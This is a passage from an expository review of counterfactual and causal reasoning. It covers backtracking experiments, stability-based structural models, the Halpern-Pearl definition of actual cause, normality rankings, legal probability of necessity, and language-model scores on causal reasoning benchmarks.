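Students also explained their answers in the first experiment. In the "had not operated" group, 65 percent of the explanations worked back from the idle component to its causes, compared with 32 percent in the "had failed" group. A failure suggests a fault inside the component itself, so it isn't evidence about the component's causes. When a link was only usually reliable, students tended to say that the cause would still have operated and to blame the link. Rips and Edwards reported both patterns again in a 2013 journal article, *Inference and Explanation in Counterfactual Reasoning*.

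Scores near zero are far from what either rule predicts for a device that never misfires. The averages do show that people respond to information about why the supposed event would have happened, which Pearl's rule does not use.

### Asking about the cause first

The two sets of experiments produced different results even for the same graph with fully reliable links. Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed that Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about the final effect before the first cause. Rips and Edwards let people answer in any order, and most started with the cause.

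Gerstenberg and colleagues repeated Rips and Edwards's "had not operated" condition with 40 people online. The average answers to its 72 questions closely matched the originals, with a correlation of 0.92. For a reliable device in which D needed both B and C, 24 people backtracked when they imagined that B had not operated, and 8 followed Pearl's rule.

They then gave 320 new people one device each and fixed the order of the questions. Half the participants answered about A, then C, then D, and the other half answered in reverse. Nobody could go back and change an answer. The table shows how many people gave a full set of answers that fitted each rule:

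| | Pearl's rule | Hiddleston's rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first (160 people) | 42 | 36 | 82 |
| Effect first (160 people) | 68 | 15 | 77 |

For the device that works like the firing squad, the average answer to whether D would still have operated was 0.5 when the question came first and 0 when it came last. Neither rule predicts that question order affects the answer.

Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people think through only part of the system at a time. In the firing squad example, someone who starts with the prisoner notices that C's shot was enough and answers that the prisoner would still have died. When they reach the commander, they have one marksman who shot and one who didn't, and they aren't sure what to conclude about the order. Someone who starts with the commander must immediately decide whether B disobeyed or received no order, and people disagree about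 that.

Order can't be the whole explanation. When people chose their own order, they mostly started with the cause, and three times as many backtracked on that device as followed Pearl's rule. When the experimenters made people start with the cause, slightly more followed Pearl's rule than backtracked. Gerstenberg and colleagues speculate that people in the first study backtracked more because they saw many devices, some reliable and some not, which drew their attention to whether their answers were consistent with the causal laws.

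### Looking for an explanation

Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann (2012), in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning*, argue that people backtrack because they want to explain the supposition. For example, it isn't raining and Bill isn't carrying an umbrella. If he were, would the streets be wet? Someone who wonders why he would have brought one may imagine a rainy day and answer yes, even though carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain. In their account, the more surprising a supposition is, the more it needs an explanation.

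Han, Jiménez-Leal and Sloman (2014), in *Conditions for Backtracking with Counterfactual Conditionals*, propose that people backtrack if and only if they need to, to make sense of a whole statement. They described a device in which A causes both B and C and all three are idle. They told students that if B were operating, C would be operating, and asked whether A would be. Only A connects B with C, and 68 percent of 37 students said yes. When B also caused C directly, the statement made sense without A, and only 36 percent of another 36 students said yes. The difference supports the proposal, but "if and only if" is too strong, because about a third of the students in each group did the opposite of what it predicts.

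### Letting the background change

Neither rule explains why the same person might backtrack in one case and not in another. Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, extend Pearl's model to allow for both. Pearl keeps every exogenous variable at its actual value. In their extended structural model, each one keeps its value with probability s, which they call stability, and otherwise gets a new value drawn at random from its usual distribution:

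P(U′ = u′ | U = u) = s × [1 if u′ = u, otherwise 0] + (1 − s) × P(U = u′)

Here U is the exogenous variable in the actual world and U′ is its counterpart in the imagined one.

In their example, somebody cooks bacon on 90 percent of mornings. The smoke sets off an alarm nine times out of ten, depending on air currents, and nothing else sets it off. This morning there was bacon and the alarm sounded. Would there still have been bacon if the alarm had been silent?

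Let s be 0.5. The probability of bacon in the imagined morning, before we take the silent alarm into account, is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The probability that the air currents would carry smoke to the alarm is also 0.95. If we imagine simply observing that the alarm is silent, then either there was no bacon or the smoke missed the alarm:

P(silent) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975

P(bacon and silent) = 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

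P(bacon | silent) = 0.0475 / 0.0975 = 0.487

If we imagine instead that somebody disabled the alarm, its silence is no evidence about whether there was bacon, and the probability of bacon stays at 0.95. The model can therefore account for the difference between "not operating" and "prevented from operating". The model also predicts less backtracking when causes are unreliable, which matches how people reason. If the alarm misses the smoke half the time, the probability of bacon after observing that the alarm is silent rises from 0.487 to 0.83.

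Pearl's rule is the special case in which the stability, s, is 1 and every supposition is an intervention. If s is 0, what happened this morning makes no difference. Lucas and Kemp ran six experiments and reanalysed four of Rips's. A stability of 0.53 best fitted the data from their own experiments. They report that the model predicted people's judgments better than Pearl's rule or Rips's version of Hiddleston's rule.

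Lucas and Kemp's model includes Pearl's rule and adds to it, so outperforming that rule is not very impressive. The comparison with Hiddleston's rule is more informative because the two make different assumptions about which worlds people consider. Suppose either bacon or burnt toast is enough to set off an alarm, and this morning there was neither. If the alarm had sounded, Hiddleston's rule allows bacon or burnt toast but not both, since one change is enough, while Lucas and Kemp's model also allows both. If people cook bacon on 90 percent of mornings and burn toast on 30 percent, a stability of 0.5 gives a 13 percent chance that both would have happened if the alarm had sounded.

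A later experiment also supports the idea that people infer hidden causes before they imagine alternatives. In *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (2023), Quillien and colleagues described a fictional animal's diet and asked questions such as how much an animal that ate one berry could plausibly have eaten instead. When the amount eaten was evidence about an earlier cause, people inferred the state of that cause and used it to judge which other amounts were plausible.

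### A general rule for backtracking

von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, define backtracking for any SCM. One of their examples has three equations:

X = U_X

Y = X + U_Y

Z = X + Y + U_Z

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the exogenous variables must be 1, 1 and −1. What would X and Z have been if Y had been 3? An intervention on Y leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking keeps all three equations, so something in the background must have been different, and there are many possibilities:

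| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on Y | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking, only U_Y changes | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking, only U_X changes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Backtracking, both change equally | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

To choose among them, we have to say how likely each alternative background U* is, given the actual background U. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write this as a probability distribution, P_B(U* | U). If small changes are more likely than large ones, and U_X and U_Y change equally easily, the last row is the most probable. We then use ordinary probability to update on both what happened and what we are supposing, and solve the unchanged equations.

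The extended structural model is one choice of P_B. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider it restrictive because each exogenous variable either keeps its exact value or takes a new one that doesn't depend on the old one. The model can't represent the idea that a warm day might have been slightly warmer. But their definition leaves P_B open, so it can't be used to make predictions about people until someone specifies P_B.

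Backtracking can't replace intervention because its answers contain no information about the direction of causation. Suppose X and Y always have the same value. This might be because X causes Y, because Y causes X, or because some background factor sets both. Backtracking gives the same answer in all three models, that X would have been different if Y had been. Intervening on Y changes X only in the model where Y causes X.

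Backtracking also can't handle a supposition that breaks a causal law. In the firing squad example, it gives no answer to what would have happened if B had ignored the order, because no background conditions make B disobey. Pearl's rule does give an answer, which is that the prisoner would still have died.

### Do people always backtrack?

Navarre, Quillien and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, reanalysed the answers of Gerstenberg's 320 participants. They suggest that people treat their earlier answers as facts about the imagined world. Someone who has already said that the prisoner would still have died would take that as evidence that the commander gave the order, so the best explanation for B not shooting is that B ignored the order.

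They compared four models, with and without backtracking and with and without this commitment to earlier answers. Each model learned from seven of the eight experimental conditions and then predicted the eighth. The table shows the average prediction error, where lower is better and random guessing scores 83.2:

| | Ignores earlier answers | Builds on earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's rule | 77.2 | 72.2 |
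| Backtracking | 75.4 | 64.6 |

The best model includes both backtracking and commitment, and it reproduces the order effects. In its best fit, people kept each earlier answer in mind about two thirds of the time. Commitment improved the predictions more than backtracking did, whichever came first.

Navarre and colleagues conclude that people always backtrack, though often only to an unmentioned cause. When people keep the order in place, they imagine that B ignored it, which the model represents as a change in an exogenous variable. But a change that affects only whether B obeys has the same consequences as an intervention on B. The experiment therefore gives little reason to say that people always backtrack rather than that they sometimes imagine an intervention, since both describe the same answers. The model also has ten adjustable parameters, and in the best fit A had only a 59 percent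 chance of making B operate, although the devices were supposed to be perfectly reliable.

In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026) taught 47 students that, in mice, hormone A usually causes hormone B, and that hormones B and C each usually cause hormone D. Each student made 56 judgments, enough to study students individually. Some judgments were about mice in general, and others were about how a particular mouse might have been different. Every counterfactual question was about what would be likely if a hormone "had been observed" to be absent or present. That wording invites backtracking, so the study doesn't show how people interpret a plain "if".

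The extended structural model fitted 40 percent of the students best, and a new model fitted another 29 percent best. The new model replaces stability with a short series of changes like the mutation sampler's, starting from the background conditions inferred from the actual mouse. Overall, the two models fitted about equally well. A model that ignored the actual mouse fitted another 21 percent of the students best.

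Stability varied widely among students. In their counterfactual judgments, a few kept nearly everything about the actual mouse and others kept nothing. The median stability was 0.26, about half of Lucas and Kemp's figure. Both models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with the average counterfactual judgments, but the correlation for individual students averaged only 0.64.

The two models made one error that Pearl's rule would avoid. Some mice had hormone C but not B, and students imagined that C had been absent too. The models predicted a substantial chance that B would be present in the imagined mouse, because they partly redraw the background. The students seemed to assume that B would still be absent. Rehder and colleagues suggest this was because imagining C absent gave the students no reason to change B, since C has no effect on B and shares no cause with it. If so, a single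 stability for the whole background is too simple, and people may mostly change the parts that could explain the supposition.

### An error or a different question?

"If B had not shot" doesn't specify why B would not have shot, and the two rules assume different reasons. A court that wants to know whether B's shot made a difference should hold the order fixed. The shot made no difference, because C would have killed the prisoner anyway. An investigator who wants to know what B's not shooting would have revealed about the commander should backtrack, because Pearl's rule keeps the order in place whatever B does. Von Kügelgen and colleagues take this view and quote the philosopher James Woodward, who considers backtracking appropriate for diagnosis but not for deciding whether one thing causes another.

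So backtracking usually answers a different question, and using it to answer the court's question is an error. For example, it would be a mistake to argue that B's shot made the difference between life and death because, if B had not fired, there would have been no order.

Other answers are wrong under either reading. Someone who says that neither the commander nor C would have acted, but that the prisoner would still have died, leaves the death without a cause. About half of Gerstenberg's participants gave sets of answers that fitted neither rule, though not all of these were contradictory, since people could answer "might have" if they were unsure which reading the experimenter intended. It is also hard to tell whether the effect of question order shows inconsistency, because asking about the commander first may suggest that the order to fire is open to change, which alters the question.

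People's disagreement with Pearl's rule in these experiments changes with a word like "failed" or with the order of the questions, so it is too inconsistent to count against the rule itself. It is much better evidence against the claim that people interpret every counterfactual as an intervention. When Sloman and Lagnado said explicitly that something had prevented an event, most students answered that its cause would still have occurred, and 75 to 80 percent did so even in problems with a more complicated graph than the rocketship's.

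## Does the ladder explain judgments about what caused an event?

Pearl puts questions like "Was it X that caused Y?" at the third level. The simplest counterfactual rule for answering them is the but-for test, which lawyers often use. It counts X as a cause if Y would not have happened without it. (Pearl's probability of necessity is a probabilistic version.) In the firing squad, marksman B's shot fails this test because C also fired, so the prisoner would have died anyway. But it would be odd to conclude that B's shot played no part in the death, so people can agree on every counterfactual and still need a better rule.

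### Two rocks and one bottle

In an example of what philosophers call preemption, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test.

Joseph Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The model of the rock-throwing example has five variables: whether Suzy throws (ST), whether Billy throws (BT), whether each rock hits the intact bottle (SH and BH), and whether the bottle shatters (BS).

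SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0

BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1; otherwise BS = 0

In Halpern's version, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y in unit u if it meets three conditions. X can be one variable or several together.

- X = x and Y = y both happened.
- For some other value x′ and some set of other variables W, Y would not have been y if X had been x′ while W kept its actual value w. In symbols, Y_{x′, w}(u) ≠ y. (W can be empty, which gives the but-for test.)
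- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and BH stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, so her throw meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because the bottle survives if we remove her throw and hold BH at its actual value, 0. A single throw has no smaller part, so hers is an actual cause. Billy's throw fails the second condition because Suzy's rock still hits, whatever we hold fixed.

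Earlier versions of the definition also let us set W to values it never had, so some events wrongly counted as causes. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner with another gun. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading was a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C hadn't. Halpern's version keeps W at its actual values, so we can't suppose that B shot, and A's loading isn't a cause.

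In the firing squad, neither shot is a cause on its own, but the two together are. Halpern calls each shot "part of a cause" and suggests that this is often what people mean by "cause". Similarly, suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, neither company is a cause on its own, but the two together are. If it takes 80, the larger polluter is the only cause, although the law would typically hold the smaller one partly responsible.

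The answer depends on the choice of variables. If the model included only whether each child throws and whether the bottle shatters, the two children would be interchangeable, and neither throw would be a cause on its own. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is right, so a definition has to be judged largely by whether it agrees with what people say about particular cases.

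### Different stories with the same equations

Now imagine two bodyguards who want to look like heroes. The first puts an antidote in their employer's drink. The second waits until the antidote is in, then adds poison, which the antidote neutralises. Without the antidote, the second bodyguard would have added no poison. Most people, though not all, deny that the antidote caused the employer to survive. But the story has the same structure as the rocks:

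| Rocks | Bodyguards | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy's rock hits | The first bodyguard adds the antidote | Yes |
| Billy throws | The second bodyguard waits for the antidote | Yes |
| Billy's rock hits | The drink stays free of poison | No |
| The bottle shatters | The employer survives | Yes |

Billy's rock hits the bottle if he throws it and Suzy's rock hasn't already hit. The bottle breaks if either rock hits it. The poisoning case has the same structure. The drink stays free of poison if the second bodyguard waits and the antidote hasn't been added, and the employer survives if the drink contains the antidote or is free of poison. A definition of causation that relies only on this structure must therefore count the antidote as a cause if it counts Suzy's hit as one.

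Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism. They compare the bodyguards with a backup assassin who will poison a drink if the first assassin doesn't. Ned Hall and Hitchcock had both discussed such cases in 2007. Once we relabel the variables, the two stories agree on every query at all three levels of the ladder, so no definition that uses only the SCM can separate them. Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations".

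### Adding what is normal

Halpern and Hitchcock extend structural causal models by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. "Normal" covers what usually happens, what laws or morals require, and how a heart or an engine is supposed to work. On their account, to show that X caused Y, we must find a world without X in which Y doesn't happen and which is at least as normal as the actual one.

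They apply the rule to the 2005 definition. For Suzy's throw, we can use a perfectly normal world in which neither child throws and the bottle stays whole. In the corresponding world for the bodyguards, the second adds poison without waiting and the employer dies. Halpern considers this world much less normal than what happened, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

Halpern also recommends combining normality with the 2015 definition, but this combination has a problem with the rock-throwing example. The definition cannot use the world in which neither child throws, because Billy did throw. It allows only the alternative in the third row of the table of throws, in which Billy's accurate throw misses. Anyone who excludes that world as abnormal has to deny that Suzy's throw broke the bottle.

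The ranking also explains why people name one cause out of many. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen, but a world without oxygen is so abnormal that people mention only the match. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, they might name the oxygen instead. Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to describe disagreements about causes. For example, some flowers die in hot weather after a neighbour doesn't water them, and philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's inaction was a cause. Those who call it a cause rank watering as at least as normal as not watering, while the others treat doing nothing as the normal state.

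### Is this still causation?

Many philosophers think picking out one cause in this way is a mistake. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called singling one out "invidious discrimination". Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, writes that the new accounts get "incredulous stares" because normality seems partly subjective, while causation seems objective.

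Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables. In their view, judging what caused a particular event is a more specialised activity that serves purposes such as assigning responsibility, so values can legitimately affect it. Huber instead proposes combining the equations and the normality ranking into a single, objective ordering of possible worlds. This would make the theory tidier, but it is hard to see how an objective ordering could include an office rule about who may take pens, and such rules affect what people say caused an event.

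Halpern and Hitchcock's reply is reasonable, but in it they concede that the ladder alone doesn't explain these judgments. A ranking that can represent several opposing views of the dead flowers also predicts very little until somebody sets it independently, which is sometimes impossible. They point out that if the only rule is "don't cause problems", we have to know who caused the problem before we can say who broke the rule.

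### Rule-breakers and unlikely events

In a 2008 experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. The problem would not have occurred without both of them, so the equations treat them alike. When another group repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the gap was smaller: 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When professors were also allowed to take pens, the ratings were 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant.

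Perhaps people simply blame the rule-breaker and express this as a claim about causes. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, tested a case where blame and counterfactual reasoning should have opposite effects. In one of their stories, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and a motion detector goes off. Billy either is or isn't supposed to be there. For some participants the detector needs two people to set it off, and for others one is enough. A second experiment used unlikely events instead of broken rules. After excluding people who failed questions about the stories, the researchers had 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second. The table shows average agreement, from 1 to 7, that Billy or the event in question caused the outcome:

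| | Both causes needed | Either one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Billy breaks no rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Likely event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

When either cause was enough on its own, people considered the rule-breaker less of a cause, which is hard to explain by blame. Blame may still play some part. When both causes were needed, breaking a rule raised causal ratings less in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people were reluctant to credit a wrongdoer.

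Icard and colleagues predicted the reversal. They propose that people imagine alternatives and are more likely to imagine normal ones. If they imagine the cause absent, they check whether it was necessary. If they imagine it present, they check whether it would have been sufficient:

strength = P(absent) × necessity + P(present) × sufficiency

Let c be the probability that people imagine Billy in the room, and a the probability that they imagine Suzy there. If it takes both of them to trigger the detector, Billy was necessary, and he would be sufficient whenever Suzy is there, so his strength as a cause is (1 − c) + ca. If either is enough, he was unnecessary but sufficient, so his strength is c. Suppose a is 0.8, and c falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when Billy isn't allowed in. His strength then rises from 0.84 to 0.96 if both are needed, and falls from 0.8 to 0.2 if either is enough.

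In a later experiment with 1,008 people, Knobe, Icard and their colleagues confirmed another prediction of the formula, that breaking a rule raises a person's rating more if the other person breaks one too. But the formula is wrong about how the effsizes compare when both causes are needed and when either is enough. A change in c changes the strength (1 − a) times as much when both are needed, so the effect should never be larger in that case. In both experiments it was larger, by 2.24 points to 0.93 for broken rules and 1.00 to 0.78 for unlikely events. Blame could explain some of the discrepancy for broken rules, but it could hardly explain the one for unlikely events.

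### Correlation across imagined cases

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, use the extended structural model's account of how people imagine alternatives. People then judge how strongly the cause and the outcome are correlated across the cases they have imagined. (The general version averages the effects of interventions, but in simple graphs without confounders it comes to the same thing.)

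In their example, Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins if she gets a green ball from the first and a blue ball from the second, which she does. One ball in ten is green in the first box, and four in ten are blue in the second. Suppose that when people imagine alternatives, each draw keeps its actual result with a probability (the stability) of 0.73, the value that best fits their experiments, and is otherwise redrawn. People would then imagine a green ball with probability 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.757 and a blue one with probability 0.838. Winning has a correlation of 0.75 with drawing green and 0.58 with drawing blue, so the green ball, which was less likely, seems more of a cause. If either colour had been enough to win, the correlations would be 0.36 for green and 0.46 for blue, so the blue ball would seem more of a cause.

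This rule also gets the order right. With the same invented figures for Billy, when both people are needed, his strength as a cause is 0.89 if he breaks the rule and 0.70 if he doesn't. When either person is enough, it is 0.21 if he breaks the rule and 0.23 if he doesn't. This reversal is now very small, though, while the reversal in the ratings was clear.

The two models also differ on the other cause. When either person alone is enough, Icard and colleagues' formula gives Billy the same strength however likely Suzy was to come, whereas Quillien and Lucas predict that people will see him as less of a cause the more likely she was to come. Earlier experiments had found no such effect, but a 2019 study by Adam Morris and others found one. Both models fitted the data from nine earlier studies well, but Quillien and Lucas report that theirs did better in four new experiments with more complicated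 rules.

They assume that people imagine alternatives in the same way when they answer "what if" questions and when they pick out causes. But the stability value of 0.73 is well above those that fitted answers to "what if" questions. Rehder and colleagues asked the same students for both kinds of judgment, and no model captured all the results.

Neither theory of selection explains why Suzy's throw counts as a cause and Billy's doesn't. Quillien and Lucas assume that people rule out Billy's throw before comparing causes. Their theory would still need something like Halpern and Pearl's definition for that first step.

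### Imagining where a ball would have gone

*Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition* points out that written stories often state what would have happened. This makes them a weak test of whether people imagine alternatives. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues instead show people videos of colliding billiard balls. Ball A hits ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it, and viewers judge whether A caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so.

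In a 2017 study, researchers tracked viewers' eyes during the videos. Viewers who had to judge causation often looked along the path B would have taken if A had not been there, although nothing on the screen showed it. Viewers who only had to judge the outcome looked there much less often. The more certain people were that the outcome would have been different without A, the more strongly they agreed that A was the cause.

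Gerstenberg's *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment* compares pairs of videos in which the balls move identically but would have moved differently without the collision. For example, one video might have a brick that ball B never touches, standing in the path B would otherwise have taken. People's judgments differed dramatically within such pairs, which rules out any theory that explains those judgments only by what actually happened.

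The model compares the video with a simulation in which A is missing. This follows Pearl's procedure but uses rough knowledge of physics instead of a few equations, so it supports his view that such judgments need the third level. The model also goes beyond the but-for test because it checks whether A affected how the outcome came about, as well as whether the outcome came about at all. For example, Suzy's throw affected how the bottle broke, even though the bottle would have broken anyway.

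### Forces, processes and possibilities

Some philosophers define causation by a physical process that connects cause and effect, for example by passing on energy. In psychology, Phillip Wolff proposed in 2007 that people recognise causation from patterns of forces. A force causes a result if it pushes an object towards that result when the object wasn't already tending towards it. It enables the result if the object was already tending that way, and it prevents the result if it stops the object from getting there. When people watched animations of a boat pushed by fans, the verbs they chose mostly matched these patterns.

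Such theories explain the rocks more easily than any counterfactual definition, since Suzy's rock struck the bottle and Billy's never touched it. They also explain why the neighbour's failure to water the flowers seems a doubtful cause. But they have trouble explaining why that failure seems more of a cause if the neighbour had promised to water them, and they can't explain why judgments differ between videos in which the actual forces are identical. People probably consider both physical contact and what would have happened otherwise, and an SCM can represent contact by including variables such as SH and BH.

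The theory of mental models holds that people represent a causal claim as a list of possibilities. Roughly, "the match caused the fire" rules out a struck match without a fire, while "oxygen enabled the fire" rules out a fire without oxygen. This separates causes from background conditions without ranking possibilities by how normal they are, but a list of possibilities does not show which event caused the other.

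Byrne (2016) reviews evidence that people often think "if only" without being asked. But what they wish had been different isn't always what they call the cause. In a 1996 study by David Mandel and Darrin Lehman, participants read about a man who took an unusual route home and was hit by a drunk driver. They tended to wish that he had taken his usual route, but they named the drunk driver as the cause. The unusual route and the drunk driver were both necessary for the accident and both abnormal, so neither the but-for test nor a simple preference for abnormal causes explains the difference.

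### Learning from explanations

Judgments about causes sometimes depend on how a rule is expressed. Halpern discusses a lamp controlled by three switches, each with three positions. The lamp is on if at least two switches match or, equivalently, if some position is unused. Suppose one switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. The switch at 1 seems irrelevant under the first description, but it is reasonable to call it a cause under the second. Halpern distinguishes the two descriptions by adding variables for the mechanism.

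Konuk (2025), in *Causal explanations and continuous computation*, finds similar effects in games where players draw coloured balls from several urns. If a player can win with A and B together or with C and D together, people prefer explanations that don't mix the pairs. They also treat "A and B" as a cause in its own right, and the rating they give it isn't simply the sum or average of their ratings for A and B. An SCM can represent much of this with an extra variable for each winning pair, and Konuk shows how to extend the sampling models to groups of causes. But if researchers add such variables only after seeing people's answers, the model doesn't explain those answers.

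Konuk's learning experiments are harder to explain with SCMs. Participants saw a few rounds of a game with four urns and had to work out the rule for winning from tens of thousands of possibilities. They did noticeably better when told which ball had caused a win. An ideal Bayesian listener would consider every rule that fit the rounds and estimate how likely a speaker who knew that rule would be to give that explanation. Konuk reports that this kind of inference over SCMs misses important patterns in participants' answers. It would also make explanations harder to use, because the listener would have to work out the speaker's reasoning as well as the rule.

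Konuk suggests that an explanation simply directs attention to the ball it names, and a neural network built on this idea fitted the answers better. This result counts against the claim that people learn by weighing up all the SCMs that fit what they have seen. It doesn't show that SCMs are the wrong way to describe what people are trying to learn, because the rule of the game is still a structural equation. Adding normality or more variables to the model wouldn't help, because the problem lies in how people search for a rule.

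## How is causal reasoning graded against the ladder?

Anyone can check a causal argument against the ladder without knowing how its author reached the conclusion. Pearl describes an "inference engine" that takes a query, some assumptions and some data, and returns either an answer or a report that the query is not identifiable. For an argument in ordinary words, a similar check has five steps:

1. Write the claim as a query.
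2. Name the level of the query.
3. Name the level of the evidence.
4. List the assumptions that connect the evidence to the query.
5. Look for another model that fits the evidence and the assumptions but reverses the claim.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) gives a typical business example in which a firm's staff spent 40 percent less time writing reports after it adopted generative AI. If a manager at another firm concludes that AI would save time there too, the claim is interventional but the evidence is observational. The manager has to assume that nothing else affecting report-writing changed at the first firm. A rival model, in which the savings came from a simpler workflow introduced at the same time, would also fit the evidence. The conclusion may still be true, but the argument doesn't support it until someone rules out the rival model.

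Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, call it "rung collapse" to answer an interventional or counterfactual query with evidence sufficient only for a lower level. Their further claim that lower-level data cannot answer higher-level queries is too strong, because researchers can estimate a drug's effect from hospital records if the right adjustment is possible. Crossing levels is an error only when no assumption justifies it, so the fourth step matters more than the mismatch between query and evidence.

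According to *TRACE* (2026), arguing for longer cannot by itself raise the level of the evidence, though a debate can bring in new evidence or expose an assumption that both sides then accept.

### The lost coin bet

Wang and colleagues borrow an example from a 2017 textbook in which a player calls heads on a coin flip and misses out on $10,000. A friend says, "You should have called tails." This is true as a counterfactual claim about that particular flip, because calling tails would have won the money. If the friend means that calling heads was a bad decision, the claim is interventional and false, because both calls had the same expected payoff.

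The counterfactual answer assumes that the call does not influence the coin. In a rigged game, a hidden device could wait for the call, then make the coin match it in a random half of the rounds and mismatch it in the others. A player who lost a round would have lost with either call, so calling tails would not have helped. Yet the records of calls, coins and payouts would look the same as in the fair game, and so would the results of any experiment that set the call or the coin. To rule out the rigged game, we need to know something about the mechanism, for example that the coin had already landed under a cup before the player spoke.

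### Did the exposure cause the illness?

Pearl describes the standard of proof in civil courts as the but-for test combined with "more likely than not". The probability of necessity therefore has to be above one half:

P(Y_0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1) > 1/2

Suppose an employer exposed a worker to a chemical and the worker fell ill. A study without confounding finds that 30 percent of exposed people get the illness, compared with 20 percent of unexposed people. The study supplies interventional evidence for a counterfactual claim, so the fifth step is to look for models that fit the same two risks. The table shows four of them, per 100 people:

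| | Ill either way | Ill only if exposed | Ill only if not exposed | Never ill | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure protects nobody | 20 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 1/3 |
| Exposure protects 5 people | 15 | 15 | 5 | 65 | 1/2 |
| Independent potential outcomes | 6 | 24 | 14 | 56 | 4/5 |
| Exposure protects as many as possible | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 1 |

In every row, 30 people fall ill if everyone is exposed. The probability of necessity is the share of those 30 who fall ill only if exposed. As with risks of 60 and 40 percent, this share can be anything from 1/3 to 1.

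The relative risk is 1.5, below the threshold of 2 that courts have often required, but the chemical probably did cause the worker's illness if it protects more than 5 people in 100 from that illness. That much protection is unlikely for most poisons but quite possible for, say, a drug that prevents some strokes and causes others. A worker who presents only this study has still failed to prove the case, because the probability that the chemical caused the illness could be below one half. But a court that treats the study as proof that the employer did not cause the illness is assuming that the chemical protects hardly anyone.

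A study that records only who ever fell ill can also miss that an exposure made someone ill earlier. Someone who fell ill at 50 because of the exposure, but would otherwise have fallen ill at 70, may count as "ill either way" even though they lost 20 healthy years because of it.

Wang and colleagues mention a debate about whether courts should rely on interventional or counterfactual quantities. The coin bet suggests that courts sometimes need both. An adviser who recommended calling heads was not careless, because that advice was as good as any other, but it did cost the player $10,000.

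### Scores at each level

Researchers have graded language models by ladder level since at least 2023, when Zhijing Jin and colleagues published CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question gives a causal graph and the relevant probabilities, so the answer can be calculated. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 62 percent and the first LLaMA model 44 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

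Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, published a test in April 2026 that replaces the numbers with prose. It has 4,145 short passages, each with one multiple-choice question per level and five options per question. In one passage, a patient with a blocked artery goes untreated for four hours and suffers heart damage. The questions ask what cut off the blood supply, what a procedure to open the artery would achieve, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models saw no worked examples:

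| | Causal discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5, still well below the human one.

The scores fall from left to right, as one might expect from the ladder. But the first column, which Li and colleagues count as level one, tests finding a cause in the passage, whereas Pearl's first level contains only questions about association. The discovery answers come directly from events in the passage, while the other answers have to be inferred. A model might therefore do worse on counterfactuals because they require more inference, causal or otherwise. Gemini 3 Flash's errors fit this explanation, since about half of its wrong counterfactual answers were statements with no basis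 in the passage.

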